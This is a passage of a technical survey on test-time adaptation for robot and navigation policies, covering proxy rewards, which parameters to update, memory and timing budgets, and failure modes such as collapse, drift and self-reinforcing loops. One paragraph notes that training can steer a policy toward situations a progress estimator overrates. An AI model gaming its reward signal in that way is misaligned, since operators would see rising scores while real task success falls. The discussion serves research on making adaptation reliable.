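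The next table compares update intervals and two other signals in three of these conditions: a new starting pose, an unfamiliar table and an unfamiliar object. For the unfamiliar table, the paper's main results list baselines of 54.85% and 39.72%, but its averages imply 54.58% and 37.92%. The comparison below uses the implied values.

| Signal | Updated every | OpenVLA: pose | OpenVLA: table | OpenVLA: object | Nora: pose | Nora: table | Nora: object |
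|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.3 | 54.6 | 45.0 | 10.8 | 37.9 | 17.1 |
| Progress | 1 step | 40.4 | 54.1 | 43.3 | 10.8 | 40.0 | 15.4 |
| Progress | 4 steps | 41.3 | 56.3 | 46.3 | 11.3 | 42.1 | 17.5 |
| Progress | 8 steps | 42.1 | 57.1 | 46.3 | 12.5 | 44.6 | 18.3 |
| Progress | 16 steps | 42.1 | 55.4 | 45.4 | 11.3 | 43.3 | 17.5 |
| Input likelihood | 8 steps | 40.4 | 52.5 | 42.9 | 11.3 | 41.3 | 16.7 |
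| Majority vote | 1 step | 40.8 | 51.4 | 41.8 | 10.4 | 39.6 | 16.3 |

Updating after every step left OpenVLA slightly worse than no adaptation in all three conditions, even though the reward was the same. A single change in estimated progress is noisy. Averaging over eight steps gives a steadier update direction, while waiting for 16 steps delays the correction.

The input-likelihood method minimises −log p(ℓ), where ℓ is the instruction. The loss does not depend on the arm's actions, so it is the same whether the arm succeeds or fails. The majority-vote method samples eight candidate actions and gives each one a reward of 1 if it matches the most common candidate and 0 otherwise. Like the entropy step, it favours actions the model already rates as likely.

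Both signals left OpenVLA below its unadapted success rate in all three conditions, though they helped Nora on the unfamiliar table. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the majority vote, which updated after every step. When the progress reward also updated after every step, it beat the majority vote with OpenVLA on the table and the object but was 0.4 points behind on the starting pose.

### Learning from several attempts

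Bai, Gao and Shou (2025), in *EVOLVE-VLA*, use the same progress estimator but judge whole attempts. The VLA tries a task several times, and each attempt i receives a reward R_i for its estimated final progress. The method then compares it with the rest of the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) ÷ (standard deviation of R)

Group relative policy optimisation scores each attempt i by how far its estimated reward is above or below the group average. Actions from attempts with a positive score, A_i, become more likely and the others less likely. The method can therefore reinforce a robot arm's release of an object if the later grasp succeeds. If the estimator overrates all the attempts equally, subtracting the average removes the error.

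Comparing the first image of a long task with the last is unreliable. EVOLVE-VLA therefore saves milestone images, for example every 64 steps, and compares each new image with the latest milestone. The estimator returns c_i, a number from −100 to 100, and the total progress v_i becomes

v_i = v_{i−1} + (100 − v_{i−1}) × c_i ÷ 100

Two successive estimates of 50 raise the total from 0 to 50 and then to 75. The formula limits the effect of a wrong estimate near the end, but it can also hide a real accident, because even the worst possible estimate lowers a total of 90 only to 80.

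On the LIBERO simulator, EVOLVE-VLA raised the average success rate from 89.2% to 95.8%, and the rate on LIBERO's long tasks from 85.8% to 94.4%. A policy that had trained only on those long tasks improved from 0% to 20.8% success on a different group of tasks, without any demonstrations of them.

The estimator was nevertheless poor at recognising success. On 100 successful and 100 failed runs, it had an F-score of 0.20, where 1 is perfect and calling every run a success would give 0.67. In one failed run, it estimated progress at 97%. The policy may have improved anyway because the method only requires that better attempts tend to score higher than worse ones.

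Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Instincts*, do without a progress estimator. Their method, T²VLA, uses the policy's confidence over an attempt of T steps, which for VLAs that output action tokens is

c = (1/T) Σ log π(a_t | s_t)

In 2,000 simulated runs, attempts with higher confidence succeeded more often. For each instruction, T²VLA makes eight attempts, takes the most confident one as an example, and rewards the others for moving similarly. It also compares the attempts with up to five confident ones from earlier rounds, so that one bad batch has less influence. On LIBERO, this raised a VLA's average success from 91.0% to 97.2%, compared with 99.1% for a method that received the true outcome of every attempt.

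Both papers also started from policies trained on one demonstration per task, so their results are useful to compare. The starting policies were similar, but their measured success rates differed, especially on the object tasks.

| LIBERO task group | Confidence (T²VLA) | Estimated progress (EVOLVE-VLA) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 63.6% → 84.0% | 65.1% → 73.4% |
| Object | 54.9% → 74.6% | 40.1% → 70.0% |
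| Goal | 59.6% → 83.6% | 57.2% → 64.7% |
| Long | 17.3% → 11.0% | 15.1% → 37.1% |

Confidence worked well as a learning signal when the policy already succeeded in more than half its attempts. On the long tasks, it made a weak policy worse, probably because the most confident attempt was often a failure, which the policy then learned to copy. The progress estimator, which evaluates images of what actually happened, helped even a weak policy on those tasks.

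Repeated attempts are easy in a simulator, which can restore the starting position. A real robot moves objects with every attempt and can't always put them back. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that long training times could be prohibitive on real robots and that early exploration could damage the robot or its surroundings. TT-VLA doesn't need repeated attempts because it learns within a single one, but its gains were measured on different tasks, so the percentages don't show which method learns better.

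### Asking whether a run succeeded

A nurse could tell the delivery robot whether a parcel reached the right door. Researchers have studied such feedback in vision-language navigation, where an agent follows written instructions through a building. *User-Feedback-Driven Continual Adaptation for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) notes that this feedback arises naturally during long use, but most navigation models are trained once and don't learn from it.

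*Test-Time Adaptation for Online Vision-Language Navigation with Feedback-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) presents FeedTTA, which uses success or failure as a reward. *Active Test-time Vision-Language Navigation* warns that minimising entropy can make an agent overconfident in wrong actions. Its method, ATENA, requests feedback on uncertain runs, then raises the agent's confidence after a success and lowers it after a failure. In the earlier example, learning that "dry" was wrong would reverse the step and lower the probability of "dry" from 0.60 to 0.58.

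Feedback can also remain useful after one update. Ding, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Remember, Replay, Adapt*, store runs whose outcome a person has reported. Before each task, their method, R²A, retrieves the run with the most similar instruction and one random run. For each run it calculates

d = (1/L) Σ log[π_θ(a_k) ÷ π_θ₀(a_k)]

loss = −log σ(y d)

Here L is the number of actions a_k, π_θ the current policy and π_θ₀ the original one. The outcome y is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and σ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. A positive d means that the current policy is more likely to take the recorded actions than the original was. After a success, the update has a weight of 0.5 at d = 0 and 0.12 at d = 2, so replaying a run has less effect once the policy has learned from it.

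Ding and colleagues compared the methods on REVERIE, where an agent must find an object in a building. The table shows the success rates of two navigation models, HAMT and DUET, in buildings that were new to them. The IDEA method reuses knowledge from earlier adaptation without asking for feedback.

| Method | Uses feedback? | HAMT, validation | HAMT, test | DUET, validation | DUET, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
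| No adaptation | No | 33.0% | 30.4% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| Tent | No | 30.6% | 23.7% | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| IDEA | No | 34.9% | 32.8% | 56.9% | 55.1% |
| FeedTTA | Yes | 35.1% | 34.1% | 66.5% | 53.6% |
| ATENA | Yes | 34.0% | 32.6% | 68.1% | 54.3% |
| R²A | Yes | 36.0% | 35.3% | 69.8% | 58.4% |

Tent barely changed DUET's performance and worsened HAMT's. R²A did best throughout, but its gain with DUET fell from 22.9 points in the validation buildings to 5.9 in the test buildings. FeedTTA and ATENA did worse in the test buildings than IDEA, which received no feedback. Researchers commonly tune their methods on validation data, which may explain part of the difference between validation and test results.

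The gains were also modest on R2R-CE, a benchmark in which the agent moves continuously with low-level actions, as a robot does. R²A raised two models' success rates from 57% to 60% and from 59% to 63%. These figures are probably a better guide to how much the delivery robot would improve than the large gain with DUET.

Feedback on a whole run doesn't identify which action caused the result. A robot may take a wrong turn and still arrive, or make nine good decisions before a bad one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Less, Adapting Better*, therefore ask about one action in each selected run. Their method, FETA, selects runs in which the agent's entropy varies widely, then finds the step where entropy responds most strongly to a change in the action scores. This may not be the most uncertain step, because the entropy gradient is zero when all actions are equally likely. FETA then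 uses the answer to update the policy only at that step.

With DUET in the REVERIE validation buildings, FETA scored 18.3% higher than the best earlier method on a measure that also rewards short routes. In these experiments, a program supplied the answers by checking whether the action shortened the remaining walking distance. A hospital visitor watching the robot turn a corner may not know this as precisely.

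### Does a better score mean a better action?

All these methods assume that a step that improves the proxy also improves the task. For small steps, this holds when the gradients of the proxy loss and the task loss have a positive dot product. In the earlier example of wet paving and identical-looking polished stone, the proxy gradient might be (2, 1) on both surfaces. If the task gradient on the wet paving is (1, −1), the dot product is 1, and a step of size 0.1 lowers the task loss by about 0.1. If the task gradient on the polished stone is (−1, 1), the dot product is −1, and the same step raises the task loss by about 0.1.

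Engineers can run this test before release if they record courtyards with known grip and work out the correct braking commands afterwards. A positive result supports using the signal in similar courtyards, but it doesn't show what happens after many updates, because of closed-loop coupling. Training may also lead the policy towards situations that the progress estimator overrates, such as the failed run it rated at 97%. People could exploit the same weakness by changing what the camera sees.

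For the robot that slides past a door on wet paving, the signals have different practical limits:

| Signal | When it arrives | What the slide changes |
|---|---|---|
| Image rotation | With each image | Almost nothing, because the image still has the same upright position |
| Prediction entropy | With each prediction | Nothing, if the model remains sure that the floor is dry |
| Predicted image | A few steps later | The error rises, but the update may improve only the prediction |
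| Change in progress | After each action | Passing the door lowers the reward, but so may braking early |
| Several attempts | After a group of runs | Runs that stop at the door score higher, at the cost of more slides |
| A person's report | After the run, or later | The run counts as a failure, without showing when to brake |

None of these signals gives the correct braking distance, but the robot can measure how far it overshot. If it began braking 4 metres before the door and stopped 2 metres beyond it, it needed 6 metres to stop at that speed. An engineer who knows that stopping distance is the problem can use this measurement as a label, so that part of the task doesn't need a general proxy.

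## Choosing what to update within limits of time and memory

If the robot stores its braking distance as a setting, the overshoot measurement can be used to change it from 4 to 6 metres with no training and almost no memory. Most faults in a large model can't be corrected by changing one setting, because dusk or a tilted camera changes thousands of internal features at once. Engineers must then choose which parameters an update may change. Updating more parameters can correct more kinds of error, but it usually takes more memory and data, and the update uses processor time that the policy driving the robot also needs.

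### What each set of parameters can correct

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each feature. With μ as the feature's mean and σ as its spread, such a layer computes

y = γ (x − μ) ÷ σ + β

Tent trains only the scales γ and offsets β of the normalization layers. If fog halves a normalized feature, doubling its γ restores it. But changing γ and β cannot make the layer combine features in a new way.

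A latent prompt adds input vectors and leaves the model's layers unchanged, so it can only bring out behaviour that the frozen model has already learned. In *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Cygert and Masana (2026) compared latent prompts with normalisation parameters on corrupted images. They trained both with the correct labels, so the result reflects what the parameters can express rather than the quality of a proxy objective. Normalisation parameters did better than three prompt vectors at every learning rate reported. The comparison somewhat favours normalisation, because it had about ten times as many values to adjust.

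LoRA can form new combinations of features, but only within a few directions per weight matrix. Engineers can also train only selected layers. In *FORGE* (Rehan, Ali and colleagues, 2026), correcting a single layer of a small image classifier recovered between 0.4 and 17 points of accuracy, depending on the layer. Correcting the best eight layers recovered 19.6 points, more than the 18.4 recovered by correcting all 21.

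The best layers to adapt differ between models. *LeanTTA* (2025) reports that adapting the layers nearest the input works as well as adapting the whole model, or better. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026) found the reverse in a 12-block vision transformer. Correcting the features in the last four blocks raised accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%, while the same correction in the first four lowered it to 32.1%. Engineers therefore have to test the choice on their own model before release. Rehan and colleagues chose layers using one set of image corruptions and tested the choice on others. Three layers gave 93% of the full benefit.

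| What changes | Example size | What it can correct | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation scales and offsets | 24,576 numbers in a vision transformer | Features that are too weak, too strong or offset | No new combinations of features |
| Latent prompt | 2,304 numbers in the same model | A poor choice among behaviours already learned | No new behaviours |
| LoRA matrices | 131,072 numbers for one large matrix at rank 16 | Missing combinations of features, in a few directions | Needs a backward pass and stored activations |
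| Selected layers | Depends on the layers | Errors that arise in one part of the network | The wrong layers can make the model worse |
| Whole model | Billions of numbers in a large VLA | Anything the network can express | Highest memory use, and a few bad samples can damage any skill |

### Why a small update still needs a lot of memory

For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the earlier LoRA example, rank 16 means training

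2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

numbers, or 0.78% of the 16.8 million weights. The records that the training algorithm keeps shrink by the same factor. Adam, a common algorithm, stores two running averages for every trained weight. At four bytes each, they take 134 megabytes for the full matrix and about 1 megabyte for LoRA.

Activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, don't shrink in this way. Suppose a layer computes y = (W₀ + αAB)x, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The backward pass then calculates

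gradient for B = α Aᵀ g xᵀ

gradient for the layer before = (W₀ + αAB)ᵀ g

The first line contains x, so the system has to keep the layer's input in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer. The second contains W₀, so the gradient still passes through the frozen weights. If x holds 600 tokens (pieces of image or text) of 4,096 numbers each, it takes 4.9 megabytes at two bytes per number, compared with 0.26 megabytes for the two LoRA matrices.

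The same pattern holds for even smaller updates. When Cha and colleagues ran Tent, which trains only normalisation parameters, on batches of 64 images, peak memory rose from 1.6 to 9.2 gigabytes. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small robot computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, none of four methods that use a backward pass could handle that batch size. A batch of 32 images reset the whole board, because its graphics processor shares memory with the operating system. An update that runs out of memory could therefore also shut down a robot's controller. With 16 images, Tent fit in memory, using 3.3 gigabytes compared with 0.9 without adaptation.

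Training only the last layers saves more time and memory, because the backward pass can stop there and the system can discard activations from earlier layers. Training a latent prompt at the input doesn't allow this, since the gradient has to pass through every layer to reach it. The system can also save memory by recomputing activations instead of storing them, but this takes extra time.

### TTT-VLA and the latent prompt

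A detailed test of prompt updates in a VLA comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTT-VLA*. They start from π0.5, a VLA by the company Physical Intelligence, and add a latent prompt z. The model generates actions by flow matching, which means that it starts from random noise and learns the direction that leads to a good action. For a noise sample a₀, a recorded action a₁ and a mixing proportion t between 0 and 1, the training loss is

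L_action = average of ‖v(a_t, t; o, c) − (a₀ − a₁)‖², with a_t = (1 − t)a₁ + t a₀

Here v is the network's output, o the camera image, and c everything else the model receives, including the instruction and z.

A second part of the network, the state expert, uses the image, the instruction and z to predict the position of the arm's hand and how far its gripper is open. It uses the same form of loss. The robot's sensors supply the correct values, so this task needs no human labels during training or use. Predicting the arm's position requires the model to interpret the camera view, which also matters for choosing an action.

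Training minimises the sum of the action loss and the state loss. When all the data comes from one kind of robot, Zhang and colleagues take extra steps to make z carry useful information:

- In the first stage, they block the connection from z to the part that generates actions. In the second, they block it at random half the time. Without this random blocking, adding the prompt could make the original policy worse.
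- The state loss changes only z and the state expert. The action loss changes only the vision-language model and the action part.

When the data covers nine kinds of robot, each kind gets its own prompt, and both losses train it.

During use, the policy first makes about 800 attempts, or about 2,000 for one group of tests. The system stores the successes and failures in a buffer and then repeats one update:

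z ← z − η ∇_z L_state

The system updates only z, in 500 or 1,000 steps of 128 samples each. The arm then tries the tasks again with the new prompt.

The tests ran in SimplerEnv, a simulator for policies trained on recordings of real robots. The move from real to simulated images is itself a distribution shift. The table gives average success rates.

| Test | Fine-tuned π0.5 | With prompt and state task in training | After updating the prompt |
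|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 51.1% | 63.5% | 67.4% |
| Google robot, scenes matched to real photographs | 67.5% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| Google robot, varied scenes | 58.1% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| WidowX arm, after training on nine robots | 22.8% | 28.5% | 31.6% |

Updating the prompt during use added 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points. On the WidowX arm, most of the total gain came from the changes to training, before any adaptation.

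Zhang and colleagues also paired 800 WidowX runs before and after the update. Successes rose from 508 to 539, with 145 runs switching from failure to success and 114 from success to failure. The policy samples its actions at random, so some runs would switch even without an update. If switches in both directions were equally likely and the runs were independent, a difference this large between the two counts would arise about 6% of the time. The evidence for a benefit on this arm is therefore moderate, although the averages improved in all four settings.

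Many of the improvements came from single decisions. In one example, the two runs diverged after the robot had grasped a carrot, when the original policy kept pushing down and the adapted policy lifted the carrot.

Although the prompt is small, updating it took 15 to 30 minutes on eight H100s, which are data-centre processors. Each adaptation therefore used 2 to 4 processor-hours, in addition to the attempts. When Zhang and colleagues updated the prompt after every sample instead, success fell sharply. They suspect that a batch of one is too small to keep the prompt meaningful. They haven't tested the method on a real robot or compared the state task with other proxies. In its present form, the method suits a robot that can pause for half an hour at a new site and has access to a data centre.

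### A timing budget for one control step

An update during driving must not make the controller miss its deadlines. A controller that runs at 10 hertz has 100 milliseconds for each step. If the forward pass takes 40 milliseconds and the backward pass 80, a step with an update takes 120 milliseconds and misses the deadline.

TT-VLA updated after every eight actions, which reduces the average time for the backward pass to 80 ÷ 8 = 10 milliseconds per step. The average step then takes 50 milliseconds, but every eighth step still takes 120, which may be too slow for a robot that needs to brake.

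The update doesn't have to finish within one step if it runs alongside the controller. Each step leaves 60 milliseconds free, so an 80-millisecond backward pass fits into the free time of two steps if the software can interrupt it. The new parameters are ready 160 milliseconds after the eighth observation and take effect at the next step, 200 milliseconds after the observation. A robot moving at 1.4 metres per second covers 28 centimetres in that time. The software should prepare the new parameters in a separate copy and switch to them between steps, since a forward pass that mixes old and new weights could produce an action that neither set would produce alone.

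During the delay, the robot acts on stale parameters and can correct the same error twice. Suppose it overshoots by 2 metres at two doors before the first correction takes effect. Each overshoot adds 2 metres to the braking distance, which rises from 4 metres to 8 instead of 6. To prevent this, the system can discard any update calculated from an older version of the parameters.

Running the update in parallel also slows the policy down if both use the same processor. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on the same data-centre processor as a program that builds maps. The policy's response time rose by 75% when they took turns and by 230% when both ran without limits. These increases would lengthen the 40-millisecond forward pass to 70 and 132 milliseconds, and the second would miss the deadline even without an update. Reserving 90% of the processor for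 the policy kept the increase to 3%, but the mapping program then took 261% longer per image. The figures might differ for a training task, but the trade-off would be the same.

Delays can harm a robot's performance more than adaptation improves it. Pohland and colleagues ran the same π0.5 model on three processors to control two robot arms as they handed over a roll of tape and put it in a box. The model planned 50 actions at a time, and the arms carried out 20 before switching to a new plan.

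| Processor | Time to produce a plan | Success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A100, in a data centre | 60 ms | 80% |
| Jetson Thor, on board | 144 ms | 80% |
| Jetson AGX Orin, on board | 440 ms | 30% |

On the slowest processor, the arms used up their planned actions before the next plan arrived, so they stopped and started. The success rate fell by 50 percentage points when the delay rose from 144 to 440 milliseconds, a drop many times larger than the average gain from TT-VLA or TTT-VLA. There was no measurable drop when the delay rose from 60 to 144 milliseconds, so a policy that plans ahead can tolerate some delay.

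Some updates are small enough to run at every step. *NavTTT* (2026) updates its fast weights in 14 milliseconds, which adds about 4% to the time each navigation decision takes on a desktop graphics card.

### Energy, heat and fewer updates

Pohland and colleagues' mobile robot, a Stretch 3, has a 216 watt-hour battery and uses 30 watts for its motors and sensors. If its computer draws another 40 watts, a charge lasts 3.1 hours. In the timing example, updating every eighth step raises the computing time by a quarter. If the computer's power draw rises in proportion, to 50 watts, a charge lasts 2.7 hours.

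The extra power also turns into heat. Many processors slow down when they get hot, and Liu and colleagues list this as one reason the computing power available to a mobile device varies. If the forward pass slows from 40 to 60 milliseconds after an hour in the sun, each step has only 40 milliseconds left for the update. Engineers should therefore test whether a robot meets its deadlines when it is warm and running updates.

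Updating less often saves time and energy. *When to Adapt* (2026) tested this on a Spot, a four-legged robot, with a model that labels every part of a camera image. The system adapts by loading stored weights and merging them into the model, without any training. Over 2,735 images, adapting for each image added 25 minutes of computing. When a detector triggered adaptation only if the surroundings changed, the system adapted 12 times, which added 7 seconds. Each adaptation took a little over half a second in both cases. A 10-hertz controller takes five steps in that time, so the robot should either adapt in the background or slow down first.

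PACE, a method from Sójka and colleagues, stops adapting when its estimate of the best parameters differs from the previous one by less than 4.5%. It monitors the mean and variance of the first layer's features and resumes adapting when they shift. It also stores the parameters it found for each condition, so a robot that crosses the same courtyard every evening could start with the previous evening's values. The stored values would help only if the condition changes the camera's images.

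### Adapting without a backward pass

Forward-only methods do without gradients and so without stored activations. The simplest of them correct the statistics of the features directly. FORGE keeps a running mean m and spread s for each feature during use, and moves them back to the values β and |γ| that the engineers recorded before release:

x̂ = (x − m) ÷ s × |γ| + β

If a feature had a mean of 2 and a spread of 1 in training, and dusk lowers these to 1 and 0.5, a value of 1.5 at dusk becomes (1.5 − 1) ÷ 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 3. The original value is one spread above the dusk mean, and the adjusted value is one spread above the training mean.

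Rehan and colleagues designed FORGE for microcontrollers, which run models in a form that Tent can't update. Before release, engineers merge each normalisation layer into the weights of the layer before it and convert the weights to 8-bit integers. The merged model has no separate γ and β to train. On small corrupted images, FORGE raised such a model's accuracy from 50.4% to 71.3%. Tent reached 75.0% on the original model, which the microcontroller can't run.

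On the chip, the correction added 21.9 milliseconds to a forward pass of 286 milliseconds and 8.3 millijoules to the 122 millijoules it used, or 6.8% more energy. The correction took little time and energy relative to the model, but the model was a very small classifier, so this doesn't show that a VLA would fit on such a chip. Statistics from a single image are noisy, so when the robot sees one image at a time, the running mean has to change more slowly or the method fails.

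Quantisation stores a model's numbers as integers with few bits, which makes the model smaller and faster but more sensitive to shift. Engineers use familiar data to set the range that each set of integers covers. If a feature's spread halves in use, its values occupy half as many levels, which loses one bit of detail. In tests by Cha and colleagues, severe corruption lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 55.6% for a full-precision model and from 76.8% to 28.4% for a 3-bit version.

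QuAR makes a correction similar to FORGE's just before the values become integers, but applies only half of it inside the network because a full correction would pass on more of the noise in the measured statistics. It raised a 6-bit model's accuracy from 47.7% to 54.4% and made the forward pass on the Jetson 7% longer. A more elaborate method with a backward pass reached 59.1%, but it needed 23 gigabytes of memory and took five times as long per image. Forward-only correction is therefore more practical on board, though not always the most accurate.

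These corrections assume that the old statistics are still the right target. A robot parked in front of a dark wall also captures pictures with unusual statistics, although its camera works perfectly. QuAR kept its accuracy when similar pictures arrived together, because it averages over everything since the last reset, but the test still covered many different pictures, unlike a parked robot's view.

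### Estimating a gradient from forward passes

Zeroth-order methods can minimise any loss that the robot can compute, because they try out a small change and observe the result. In the simplest version, the system picks a random direction u, moves the parameters a small distance ε along it, and calculates

g ≈ [L(θ + εu) − L(θ)] ÷ ε × u

If ε is 0.01 and the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.48, the slope along u is −2, so the update moves the parameters further in that direction. In the timing example, each forward pass takes 40 milliseconds, so the two passes take 80 and meet the 100-millisecond deadline that the backward pass missed.

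The estimate measures the slope in only one random direction. With thousands of parameters, this gives little information about the other directions, so the method needs many steps or a small set of parameters. *FOZO* (2026) applies the idea to a latent prompt, and ZOA applies it to normalisation parameters. In tests by Cha and colleagues on the 6-bit model, the two methods reached 49.8% and 51.4% respectively, against 47.7% without adaptation. Both took about twice as long as a plain forward pass.

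PACE instead samples several parameter settings, ranks them by their loss on the current images, and centres the next group on the best ones. To keep the search manageable, it varies only 2,304 numbers and uses a fixed random projection to turn them into changes to 24,576 normalisation parameters. Sójka and colleagues justify this by measuring gradients over many kinds of corruption and finding that 566 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. PACE needed less than half the running time of earlier methods that use no backward pass. One of those, FOA, uses up to 28 forward passes per batch, which at 40 milliseconds each would take 1.1 seconds, too long for any control step.

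Researchers have tested these methods mainly on image classifiers, with losses that combine prediction entropy and feature statistics, so the earlier doubts about entropy as a guide to action still apply.

### Using a nearby server

A robot with too little memory could send the work to another computer. Pohland and colleagues found that the programs a mobile robot needs for mapping, planning, navigation and handling objects together take about 50 gigabytes of memory, more than the 32 gigabytes on their Jetson AGX Orin, even without any training.

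Running the policy on a server makes every action depend on the network. When Pohland and colleagues ran π0.5 on a nearby workstation, success fell from 80% to 70% after they added an average delay of 10 milliseconds in each direction. A faster server brought it back to 80%. The difference is only two attempts out of 20, so this is weak evidence. Bandwidth is a firmer limit, since three cameras without lossy compression needed about 100 megabits per second, and a few dozen such robots could fill a wireless network.

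Adaptation tolerates delay better than control does. The robot can keep its policy on board, send selected recordings to the server, and keep driving while the server trains. The download time then depends on the size of the update. At 100 megabits per second and two bytes per parameter, the rank-16 LoRA matrices for 100 large weight matrices take 2.1 seconds to download, while a full model with 3 billion parameters takes 8 minutes. The robot needs a usable policy when the connection fails, and it should check that the server trained the version it is running.

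Several robots can also share the work. Liu and colleagues describe systems in which each device trains on its own data, or in which different devices run different parts of the model. Sharing gives the hospital's robots more varied observations than any one of them collects. But if one robot has worn brakes, averaging all the robots' updates would make that robot brake too late and the others too early. The robots could share the parameters that describe the site, and each could keep a small separate set for its own body.

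### When the data stream does not wait

Most evaluations don't penalize slow methods, because the next batch arrives only after adaptation has finished. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) proposed a stream in which batches arrive at a constant rate. If a method takes twice as long as the interval between batches, it can adapt on only half of them.

In that protocol, a fallback model that runs in parallel answers for the missed batches. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, object that a small device may have no room for a second model. In their version, a single model handles everything, and a batch that arrives while it is busy is lost unless the model becomes free before the next one arrives. The overall score is

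score = share of batches served × accuracy on those batches

The test used severely corrupted images and a desktop graphics card. A new batch of 64 images arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, just enough time for the unadapted model to process it. In the table, AdaBN re-estimates feature statistics without gradients, while Tent, ETA and CMF use a backward pass.

| Method | Time per batch | Accuracy if the stream waits | Batches served | Accuracy on served batches | Overall score |
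|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

CMF was the most accurate method in the conventional test, where each new batch is held back until the model is ready, but it scored below the unadapted model when batches arrived on a fixed schedule. Nearly all of the delay added by adaptation came after the prediction. Tent, for example, delivered each prediction after 41 milliseconds and then spent another 56 milliseconds training, during which the model could not process new data. When the time between batches was four times as long, the ranking of methods was almost the same as in the conventional test. A developer can therefore rely on published rankings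 if the robot has plenty of spare computing time, but otherwise has to repeat the comparison at the robot's own frame rate.

Batches of 64 also make training look faster than it would be on a robot, which usually handles one image at a time. In *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), a test with single images took 1.3 hours without adaptation, 2.8 hours with Tent and 12 hours with SAR. SAR runs a second forward and backward pass to make its updates more stable.

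Sreeram and colleagues also tested a fixed allowance of extra computing time for the whole run, such as a drone might have for a flight. With one second per type of corruption, Tent used up its allowance after about 2% of the batches. The partly adapted model then stayed frozen and was right only 0.1% of the time. Its running feature statistics had come from too few images to be reliable. SHOT-IM, which kept the original statistics, scored 32.2% after the same cut-off. If low battery or a time limit may interrupt an update, the drone should keep using its old parameters until the new ones are complete.

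## Keeping updates from making the agent worse

An update can finish on time and still harm the agent. Five kinds of failure are common:

| Failure | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | The model gives one answer, or one of a few, to every input | Predictions concentrate while confidence stays high |
| Slow drift | Small errors from many updates add up | Performance falls over thousands of updates, often after an early rise |
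| Loss of earlier skills | Updates for new conditions overwrite what the old ones need | Scores fall on recordings of familiar conditions |
| Interference between tasks | Tasks that share parameters need opposite corrections | One task improves while another declines |
| Closed-loop coupling | A bad update leads to bad data for later updates | The agent repeats itself, or the proxy improves while task success falls |

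### Collapse, drift and interference

Minimising entropy can end in collapse, because a model that labels every image "dry" with certainty has entropy as low as a perfect model's. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused a collapse by running Tent with a very large step size on slightly noisy images. After a few steps, the model put every image in the same class. With a suitable step size, its answers stayed varied.

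Drift can take much longer to appear. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced CCC, a set of test streams of 7.5 million images each, in which one kind of image corruption fades while another grows. On an earlier stream a tenth as long, ETA, a method that ignores unreliable predictions, had reached 43.8% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model. On the medium-difficulty version of CCC, ETA scored 1.1% and the unadapted model 17.3%. A trial much shorter than the deployment can therefore miss this failure.

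Sharing a prompt between tasks sometimes lowered success when Ji and colleagues adapted latent prompts for four tasks on a simulated WidowX robot arm. One prompt trained on all four tasks lowered average success from 64.1% to 63.3%, while a separate prompt for each task raised it to 66.1%. A prompt trained on the block-stacking and eggplant tasks gained 11.5 points on the carrot task but lost 6.2 on the spoon task. Most of these changes are multiples of about one point, which suggests roughly 100 attempts per task, so a six-point difference could be due to chance. But a prompt trained on the carrot and eggplant tasks raised the average by 4.1 points, more than the separate prompts did.

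An agent can also lose earlier skills as it adapts to changing conditions. A delivery robot that adapts to a wet courtyard may afterwards brake too early in a dry corridor. Nothing it observes in the courtyard would reveal this, so engineers have to test the updated model on recordings from the corridor.

### An agent that trains itself to repeat mistakes

*No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, July 2026) describes closed-loop coupling in software agents built on language models. One test used ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands to complete household tasks. After every five steps, the system trains LoRA matrices to predict recent text, which in one version is the agent's own latest reasoning and command. If the agent keeps opening the same empty drawer, that command takes up more and more of the training text, and each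 update makes the agent more likely to open the drawer again.

They measure repetition by comparing the words W(x) in the new training text with those in each earlier text x′:

ρ = max over x′ of (words in both W(x) and W(x′)) ÷ (words in either)

If two texts each have ten different words and share eight of them, they have 12 distinct words between them and an overlap of 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67. In failed attempts, repetition rose early and stayed high, while successful attempts kept producing new text.

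Their method, aTTT, keeps every update but reduces the influence of repeated passages. Each token's loss gets the weight

w = max(0.05, 1 ÷ (1 + f))

The method counts how often each three-token sequence containing the token occurred in earlier training text, and sets f to the highest count. A token in a phrase that has occurred three times gets a weight of 0.25, while the name of a newly found object keeps a weight of 1.

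With a 9-billion-parameter model, success rose from 50.7% without training to 53.1% with plain updates and 55.7% with aTTT. In failed attempts, though, plain updates moved the model's outputs much further from the original than aTTT did. With another model, plain updates barely changed success (22.1% against 22.4%), while aTTT raised it to 24.3%. On software repair tasks, aTTT raised a larger model's success from 57.8% to 62.7%. Simply discouraging the agent from repeating words as it wrote did not help.

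The system discards the LoRA matrices after each attempt, so a harmful loop can spoil only that attempt. Repetition is a less reliable sign of failure for a robot, which may repeat an action down a long corridor because it works.

### Which part of the loop does the damage

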